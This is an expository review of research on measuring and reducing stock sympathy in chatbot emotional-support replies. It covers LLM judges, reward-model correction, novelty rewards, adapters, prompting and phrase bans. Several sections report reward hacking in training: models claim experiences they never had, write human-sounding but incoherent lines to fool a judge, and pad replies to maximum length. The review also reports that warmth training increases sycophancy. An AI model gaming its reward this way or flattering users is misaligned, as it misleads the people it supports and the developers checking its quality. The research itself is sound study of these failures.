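In the deletion test, someone cuts the stock phrases from a reply and looks at what is lost. The cut removes all of the warm reply and none of the plain one. The test is more informative on a mixed reply, such as one that opens with "I'm so sorry you're going through this" and then gives the plain reply's advice. An outsider can check that all the advice is still there after the cut, but only the person who asked for help can say whether they feel less cared for or less willing to take the advice.

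A good deletion test therefore needs two scores, one for the content and one for the recipient's reaction. None of the benchmarks above includes such a test. Bharadwaj and colleagues used the closest published method, counterfactual pairs, to study reward models, but they did not apply it to expressions of sympathy.

### One pair of replies, several scores

The table below applies these measures by hand to the two replies about the eulogy. Other readers might choose slightly different numbers.

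| Measure | Warm reply | Plain reply | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person-centredness | Middle | Low | Warm |
| EPITOME: reactions, interpretations, explorations | 2, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | Warm |
| Lend-an-Ear, combined | 3.3 | 2.3 | Warm |
| Rarity of words | Lower | Higher | Plain |
| HEART: empathic responsiveness | Better | Worse | Warm |
| HEART: attunement and resonance | Worse | Better | Plain |
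| Swap test | Fits any distressed message | Fits people stuck on a eulogy | Plain |
| Deletion test | Nothing left | Nothing removed | Plain |
| The person's own rating | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

On Lend-an-Ear, the warm reply gets 4 for validation and 2 for unsolicited advice, because "Be gentle with yourself" is a mild suggestion. The plain reply gets 5 for unsolicited advice. All other scores are 1. If the judge decided the person had in effect asked for advice, the plain reply's score would rise to 3.0, still below the warm reply's.

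The warm reply scores higher than the plain one on every scale for caring behaviour, but lower on every test of fit. Averaging the scores would hide this disagreement, which is the most useful part of the results. A reply that scores high for care and low for fit is probably stock sympathy, while one with the opposite scores may be useful but cold.

A reply that did both would score higher on most measures. An example is the earlier one that began "You have to get through Friday without your brother". It acknowledges why the line is hard to write, offers a way to start, and asks about the father.

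### How far to trust an LLM judge

Human coders are expensive, so researchers often have a language model apply these scales. Kumar and colleagues tested this practice on 50 conversations from each of four datasets, including EPITOME and Lend-an-Ear. Crowd workers, language models and three experts answered the same questions about the conversations.

The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. A four-point disagreement counts sixteen times as much as a one-point disagreement. Across 21 questions, median agreement with the experts was 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.33 for crowd workers, while the experts' median agreement with one another was 0.58.

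*Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* adapted Lend-an-Ear to score one turn at a time, with an open model called gpt-oss-120b as the judge. Its average agreement with the experts was 0.58. The figures for each dimension vary much more:

| Lend-an-Ear dimension | Experts with one another | Gemini 2.5 Pro with experts | gpt-oss-120b with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validating emotions | 0.25–0.58 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
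| Demonstrating understanding | 0.37–0.47 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Encouraging elaboration | 0.62–0.73 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| Unsolicited advice | 0.54–0.70 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Self-oriented | 0.52–0.82 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Dismissing emotions | 0.35–0.51 | 0.17 | 0.35 |

Experts agreed most about behaviour that is easy to see in the text, such as questions and advice. They agreed less about validation and understanding, which matter most for stock phrases. The models sometimes agreed with the experts more than the experts agreed with one another. This doesn't make the models better judges, because the researchers compared each model with the median of three experts, which is steadier than any one expert's opinion.

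The experts were three of the paper's authors. The models received the authors' account of good empathic communication and three scored examples for each dataset, while the crowd workers had little or no training. Some of the models' advantage over the crowd workers may come from those instructions.

The 0.58 for the turn-by-turn version needs more caution because the researchers averaged the judge's scores across each conversation before comparing them with the experts' scores, so it doesn't show how accurately the judge scores a single turn. The supporters in those conversations were also humans who wrote short messages. The researchers then used the judge on model replies of up to about 240 words, which no expert had scored.

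Experts' ratings can also differ from those of the people receiving support. One of the four datasets included ratings from people who had described a difficult situation and received a written reply. For six of the nine questions in that dataset, Kumar and colleagues could compare these recipients' ratings with those of crowd workers and experts. The crowd workers' median agreement with recipients was 0.33, and the experts' was only 0.11. A judge trained to imitate experts could therefore do so well and still be a poor guide to whether someone felt supported.

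The crowd's advantage might reflect generosity rather than better judgement. Crowd workers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of the 21 questions, perhaps because they gave writers credit for good intentions. Recipients may be generous for similar reasons, and two generous groups will agree more often even if they noticed different things.

*HEART* offers more direct evidence that LLM judges can favour stock sympathy. Its LLM judges agreed with people on 78.7% of comparisons, about as often as people agreed with one another (79.5%). Agreement dropped to 61.3% in emotionally ambiguous cases, where raters had no clear consensus. When the judges disagreed with people in these cases, they tended to choose warm replies that were not specific to the conversation, such as "I'm really sorry you're feeling this way. That sounds really tough."

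Using several LLM judges may not fix this. The judges agreed with one another 85.9% of the time, more often than they agreed with people, so they may share the same bias. If they do, a panel of three would repeat the mistake, and their agreement would make the result look more reliable.

It is less clear whether these judges also favour length. Longer replies usually scored higher in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, but not always. One version of the smaller model averaged 67 words per reply and scored 4.09 for validation, while another averaged 241 words and scored 4.10. The longer replies had a lower combined score, 3.56 against 3.90, largely because they talked about the supporter and gave more unsolicited advice.

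These comparisons are only an indirect test, because the replies also differed in ways other than length. *HEART* reduced the problem by asking both people and models for one to three sentences and reminding judges not to be swayed by wordiness. Adding the filler opening suggested for testing reward models would also test LLM judges for this bias.

### When specific replies mislead and stock phrases are right

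A specific reply can support a false belief. Suppose the grieving person had written, "The doctors say it was an aneurysm, but he died because I never made him get that cough checked." A chatbot might answer, "Of course you feel guilty. You heard that cough every Sunday, and one phone call would have saved him." This reply validates the feeling, passes the swap test and contains no stock phrases, but it is false and cruel.

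Scales for caring behaviour may miss this. A judge could give the reply high marks for validation and understanding, then wrongly mark down a better one for dismissing the guilt. LLM judges agree poorly with experts about dismissal, which makes that mistake more likely.

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that training models to be warm also makes them more sycophantic. The instructions for making replies warmer required empathy "specific to their situation and emotions" and no changes to factual details, so specific wording and accurate examples were evidently not enough to keep the trained models reliable.

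A warm reply can still be accurate. "I'm so sorry about your dad, but the cough didn't cause the aneurysm" is warm and corrects the mistake. But because some warm replies are inaccurate, a measure of support needs a separate check for truth, using messages in which people state false beliefs about their own situation. Otherwise, a developer could replace stock sympathy with personalised agreement and record it as an improvement.

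A stock phrase can also be the best reply. If someone writes only "My dad died an hour ago", there are almost no details to respond to. Many friends would say "I'm so sorry". That reply would score badly for word rarity, and it would fail the swap test because it would fit thousands of other messages.

Researchers can compare the details a reply addresses with the details the user gave. A stock reply to five sentences about a brother, a funeral and an unfinished eulogy leaves out a lot that it could have addressed, but a stock reply to "My dad died an hour ago" leaves out very little. If a developer penalised both replies equally, the model might learn to invent details about the father or to question someone who isn't ready to talk.

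## Ways to reduce stock phrases and what they cost

A developer who wants a chatbot to use fewer stock phrases can correct the reward model, train the chatbot towards a different goal, give it better instructions or ban the words. Any of these could remove something useful, because people like replies that follow the usual template, and Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that models may have learned a set of behaviours that works. Much of the evidence comes from related problems, such as vague answers and repeated names in fiction.

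### Correcting the reward model

A reward model may score caring phrases highly only because they tend to appear in good replies. If so, a developer can break the association with new training examples. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried this on the five features they had studied, using a method called counterfactual data augmentation:

1. Find a pair of replies in the reward model's training data where neither reply has the feature, such as vagueness.
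2. Have GPT-4o rewrite the losing reply to add the feature.
3. Add the new pair to the training data, with the original winner still marked as better.

The researchers then retrained the reward models on these pairs, mixed with ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena.

They did not test the method on sympathy, but it would be easy to apply there. Suppose the winning reply advises someone to write the end of a eulogy first, and the losing reply is "Just read out a poem." The losing reply would be rewritten as "I'm so sorry you're going through this. Just read out a poem." After training on enough such pairs, the reward model should stop scoring replies higher for offering condolences.

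Retraining reduced average miscalibration, the share of pairs where the reward model disagreed with most people, from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average difference between how often reward models and people chose the exaggerated reply fell from 20.5 percentage points to 10.0. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

Miscalibration fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting, and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy, the feature closest to validation. Bharadwaj and colleagues blame overcorrection. The reward models had already chosen sycophantic replies slightly less often than people did, and retraining widened that gap.

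The method risks this problem because the added feature appears only in losing replies, so the reward model learns that the feature is bad rather than irrelevant. A reward model corrected this way might penalise "I'm so sorry" even as an answer to "My dad died an hour ago." A developer could balance the data with pairs where the better reply contains the condolence, so that the phrase no longer predicts which reply wins. It would also be worth checking first that the reward model overvalues the phrase, because otherwise the correction would create a new bias.

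The experiment covered single questions in English. The researchers tested the reward models rather than a chatbot trained with them, so we don't know how such a chatbot would comfort people.

### Rewarding a change of tactic

*Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* introduces a training method called MINT, which rewards a chatbot for using different tactics from those in the previous supporter turn. A tagger labels the tactics in each candidate reply, and a formula compares the mix with the previous turn's:

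novelty = sum over the ten tactics of Q(k) · log(Q(k) / P(k))

P(k) is tactic *k*'s share of the previous turn, and Q(k) is its share of the new reply. This is the KL divergence again, but here a larger value increases the reward instead of reducing it. The researchers add 0.1 to every tactic's count before calculating the shares, because the formula can't handle a share of zero. They also cap the result at 5.

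Suppose the chatbot's last reply to the person writing the eulogy was "Crying is completely normal. Try reading it aloud to a friend first." That is one validation and one piece of advice. Each has a share of 1.1/3, or 0.367, and each of the other eight tactics has 0.1/3, or 0.033. The person answers that the friend would have been their brother. Three possible replies would score as follows:

| Next reply | Tactics | Novelty |
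|---|---|---|
| "Of course that hurts. You could try a cousin." | Validation, advice | 0 |
| "Of course that hurts. What was he like with your dad?" | Validation, question | 0.80 |
| "So the person you'd practise on isn't coming. What was he like with your dad?" | Paraphrase, question | 1.60 |

In the bottom row, the paraphrase and the question each add 0.367 × log(0.367/0.033), or about 0.88. The missing validation and advice each subtract about 0.08.

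The researchers rescale the novelty and quality scores to run from 0 to 1 within each group of candidates, then add them, so novelty counts as much as quality. The reply with the lowest quality score in a group can tie with the one with the highest if the first is the most novel and the second is the least novel.

They also tried a reward for breadth, which gives credit for spreading one reply across many tactics. An LLM judge rated the results, with empathy and unsolicited advice both on a scale from 1 to 5:

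| Model and training | Words per reply | Rated empathy | Unsolicited advice | Tactics per reply | Stickiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, before | 70 | 3.60 | 1.99 | 4.49 | 0.51 |
| 1.7B, quality and novelty | 171 | 4.54 | 1.19 | 5.04 | 0.51 |
| 1.7B, quality and breadth | 241 | 3.56 | 2.91 | 8.57 | 0.86 |
| 4B, before | 75 | 3.75 | 2.01 | 4.65 | 0.57 |
| 4B, quality and novelty | 170 | 4.67 | 1.11 | 4.67 | 0.42 |
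| 4B, quality and breadth | 197 | 3.49 | 2.70 | 8.83 | 0.86 |

The novelty reward worked best. Stickiness stayed at 0.51 in the smaller model but fell from 0.57 to 0.42 in the larger one, which is even lower than the roughly 0.47 expected from choosing 4.67 tactics at random. Unsolicited advice fell by 40% in the smaller model and 45% in the larger one.

Most of the gain in rated empathy came from the quality reward, which alone had raised ratings to 4.42 and 4.62. With novelty added, replies were still more than twice as long as before training, and the larger model's validation score was lower, at 4.11 compared with 4.58 for quality training alone.

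The method also seems to have left stock phrases in place. The paper's appendix prints each model's sample replies to three people. Before training, five of the six replies contained "You're not alone", and after training with the novelty reward, five of the six still did. The sample is too small to prove much, but the result makes sense because the reward tracks tactics rather than wording. If the previous turn contained no validation, "You're not alone" counts as a change of tactic and can earn a reward.

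The researchers never tested the method in a live conversation, so the results can't show whether a model would keep varying its tactics once its own replies were part of the conversation. They explain that a live test would mean asking people to share their distress with an experimental system, and would need safeguards such as access to human support.

### How a new target can be hacked

The breadth reward taught both models to fit nearly nine of the ten tactics into each reply, which made the replies worse, and their rated empathy fell below its level before training. The larger model's score for shifting attention to itself rose from 1.08 to 4.23. Self-disclosure is one of the ten tactics, so a chatbot can be rewarded for variety when it claims experiences it never had.

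*Echo-N1* reports a similar problem in training a companion chatbot to sound less like an assistant. The paper trained a judge model to classify lines as written by a person or a machine, and rewarded the chatbot whenever the judge chose "person". The original judge read only the reply, and was right about 91% of the time, even on deliberately difficult examples. But a chatbot trained against it learned to write natural-sounding lines that made no logical sense in the conversation.

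The team's solution was a judge that also read the conversation. For some of its training examples, they swapped the final user messages of two conversations but kept the replies in place, so a reply could sound human but no longer fit. This is close to building a swap test into training. The new judge was right on only 31% of the difficult examples, yet the team found only this judge usable, because it balanced natural wording against coherence. A judge's accuracy on a test set apparently doesn't show how well it will work once a chatbot is training against it.

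A reward model for empathy chose the better reply in 98% of test pairs, but chatbots trained against it wrote longer and longer replies until they reached the maximum length. The better replies in its training data had usually been longer. Scoring each reply against a fixed reference answer only delayed the problem, from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000. Training was much steadier with a judge that wrote out its reasoning before comparing the reply with a reference.

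Rewarding specificity could fail too, because a chatbot might mention the brother, the funeral and Friday in every sentence. That would raise its score whether or not it helped, so a developer would need to keep reading the chatbot's replies during training.

Making a chatbot more personable can also weaken other skills. Echo-N1 scored 34.55 on its developers' test of recall, consistency and common sense, while the model it was built from scored 45.45. The developers attribute the drop to the earlier fine-tuning on example conversations, mostly role-play, rather than to the rewards.

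### Matching the empathy to the task

Some people dislike stock sympathy because they never wanted comfort. Shayegani and colleagues addressed this with adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour while its original weights stay fixed. They trained a separate adapter for each of four groups of tasks:

- distressing, personal or social situations
- learning a skill
- problems at work and career plans
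- writing and work assignments

Two of the researchers described the kind of empathy that suited each group. GPT-4o then rewrote conversations to match the descriptions, and the adapters learned from the rewritten versions.

The researchers compared the adapters with a system prompt (standing instructions given to a model before a conversation) containing the same guidance. The prompt's influence faded as conversations grew from two turns to ten, while the adapters' scores stayed fairly steady. For distressing situations, a scoring model preferred the adapter's conversations 71% of the time, the prompted model's 26% and the unmodified model's 3%. This comparison is somewhat circular because the scoring model was trained to prefer conversations that followed the same guidance.

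The gap between wanted and perceived empathy reportedly fell from 0.49 to 0.12, but this result depends on a reward model whose scores correlated at only 0.43 with users' real ratings.

Adapters can also change how much empathy a chatbot expresses without making the empathy less formulaic. In one example, someone with cancer asks how a type of immunotherapy works. The unmodified model gives mostly technical details. The adapted model also praises the person for learning about the options and says "remember, you're not alone in this journey". The researchers present this as a success because the empathy lasts into later turns. A frightened patient might welcome the words, but they would fit almost any illness.

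### Prompts and sampling

Changing a model's instructions is much cheaper than training it. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* tested a prompt with definitions of the ten tactics and an instruction to vary them. A second version added a list of the tactics used in each earlier turn and an instruction to favour unused ones.

The researchers also tried verbalized sampling, in which the model writes several candidate replies and states a probability for each. In their version, the model wrote five replies, a program discarded any with a stated probability below 0.12, and one of the rest was chosen by weighted random draw.

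| Method | 1.7B: empathy | 1.7B: stickiness | 4B: empathy | 4B: stickiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 3.60 | 0.51 | 3.75 | 0.57 |
| List of tactics | 3.90 | 0.45 | 3.88 | 0.52 |
| List and history | 3.89 | 0.40 | 3.78 | 0.40 |
| Verbalized sampling | 3.22 | 0.41 | 3.51 | 0.39 |

The prompt with the history reduced stickiness to 0.40 in both models, lower than with novelty training, and didn't make the replies longer. A developer who only wants less repetition could reasonably start with this prompt. However, rated empathy improved far less than with training, and the larger model's score for focusing on itself rose from 1.08 to 1.48. A model that keeps switching to unused tactics may also eventually have only unsuitable ones left, since someone who just wants to be heard may need validation three times in a row.

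This prompt might lose less of its effect than the one Shayegani and colleagues tried, because its list of tactics changes every turn. Finding out would require a test in live conversations.

Verbalized sampling lowered rated empathy in both models and shortened replies, from 70 words to 42 in the smaller model and from 75 to 56 in the larger one. Shorter replies contained fewer tactics, which could explain all of the drop in stickiness in the smaller model and about three-quarters of it in the larger one. Adding verbalized sampling to the tactic prompts also lowered empathy ratings.

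The researchers suspect that models this small can't use the technique well. The test may also have suited it poorly, because verbalized sampling is meant to vary the answers to one request, whereas stickiness is measured by comparing successive turns. Discarding the candidates with the lowest stated probabilities could also remove some variety.

The technique worked much better in fiction. Mozo Quesada and colleagues had 20 models write stories with placeholders for the characters' names, then propose five sets of names with a probability for each. This reduced their measure of repeated names by 89% on average. It used about 3.3 times as many tokens as writing a story normally. The technique may also suit names better than sympathy, because changing a character's name leaves the rest of the story intact, while changing a sympathetic opening can affect how the advice after it comes across.

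Another option is to use several models. Liu, Xu and colleagues (*No Single Best Model for Diversity*, 2026) trained a program to send each request to whichever of 18 models seemed likely to give the best range of answers. This raised a combined score for variety and quality from 23.8% with the best single model to 26.3%. The gain could be smaller for emotional support, where different models tend to follow the same template.

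### Banning the phrases

The most direct remedy is to stop the model from writing the phrases. The simplest way is to ban individual tokens, but this can badly damage the model's writing. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, give the example of "catatonic", which a model may write as "cat" followed by "atonic". Blocking "cat" also blocks every other word that starts with that token. When they banned 8,000 overused patterns from a model's fiction this way, its writing score fell to 28 out of 100.

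Their alternative waits until the whole phrase has appeared, goes back to its first token, makes that token less likely and chooses again:

new probability = old probability × 10^(−10s)

The setting *s* runs from 0 (no ban) to 1 (a near-total ban). Suppose a model would start a reply with the first token of "I'm so sorry" 90% of the time. At *s* = 0.1, that token's weight falls from 90% to 9%, while the other openings together stay at 10%. The model would therefore choose the same token again about 47% of the time (9/19), and the program would then let the phrase through.

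A mild setting like this could suit expressions of sympathy. If someone writes only "My dad died an hour ago", the model may have almost no good alternative to "I'm so sorry", so it would often still use the phrase. It would use the phrase less often when it had other good ways to begin.

This method removed all the banned patterns without reducing writing quality, but it slowed generation by 69–96%. Paech and colleagues therefore also used its corrections as training data. A training method designed for the purpose removed 83–92% of the banned patterns and kept writing quality within 1% of the original. Ordinary DPO on the same data lowered the writing score by 6 to 15 points.

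But a model told to avoid one phrase may start overusing another. Mozo Quesada and colleagues told each model not to use its 20 most common character names. The ban reduced the chance that two characters shared a name from about 7% to under 2%, but nearly nine-tenths of the remaining repetition came from names that had not been common before. One model, Gemma, used "Hemlock" 44 times. The names also became less natural. In English stories, the share that appeared in official US name records fell from 52% to 20%.

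A chatbot that can't say "I'm so sorry" might instead tell everyone "That sounds incredibly hard", or use a strange metaphor. When OpenAI toned down ChatGPT's stock reassurance, its sample answer still reassured the user in different words.

Vaguer instructions did not help. Telling models to avoid clichéd names slightly increased repetition in 13 of the 20 models, but the average change was small enough to be due to chance. Even a specific ban can backfire. Llama 3.3 rarely named its characters, but after it was given a list of forbidden names, it called 78 of them "Zorvath". A model that seldom offers condolences might start to do so after being given a list of condolences to avoid.

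A running count worked better than a fixed list. Mozo Quesada and colleagues combined their drafting method with a program that rejected any name once it became too common, including newly overused ones. The combination reduced repetition by 95%.

For emotional support, a separate count for each person would make more sense, since a phrase can become stale only for someone who has read it before. The developer would then have to record what the chatbot said in each person's most private conversations, which some people might mind more than the repetition.

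### Fixed wording in a crisis

Variety is a poor goal when someone may be in danger. Clinicians can check a fixed message in advance, including the emergency number, the question about immediate safety and the advice to contact someone nearby, but they can't check thousands of variations. Repetition can also be useful, because a person who ignores a phone number the first time may need to see it again. A novelty reward would discourage the chatbot from repeating it, and a phrase ban could block a sentence that clinicians had approved.

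*Echo-N1* makes a similar distinction in its plans for evaluating chatbots. For crisis intervention, it would give the most weight to stability and avoiding harmful remarks. For long-term companionship, it would tolerate a less direct path and put more weight on connection.

Fixed messages also have drawbacks. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues found that formulaic replies to people in crisis often fit poorly with what those people had said. Someone who has just described something painful may take a scripted reply as a sign that the chatbot has stopped listening.

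A developer could set exact wording only for the sentences that matter for safety. If the person writing the eulogy said they didn't want to live past Friday, the chatbot would ask the approved question about immediate danger and give the approved phone number. It could still respond in its own words to what they had said about their father and brother. The developer would exempt the approved sentences from any ban on stock phrases or reward for novelty.

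This depends on recognising a crisis. Someone who writes "this eulogy is killing me" probably needs help with the eulogy, and a hotline number might end the conversation. Someone who calmly asks who should get their father's watch "after Friday" may be in much more danger, even though the message has no obvious warning words.
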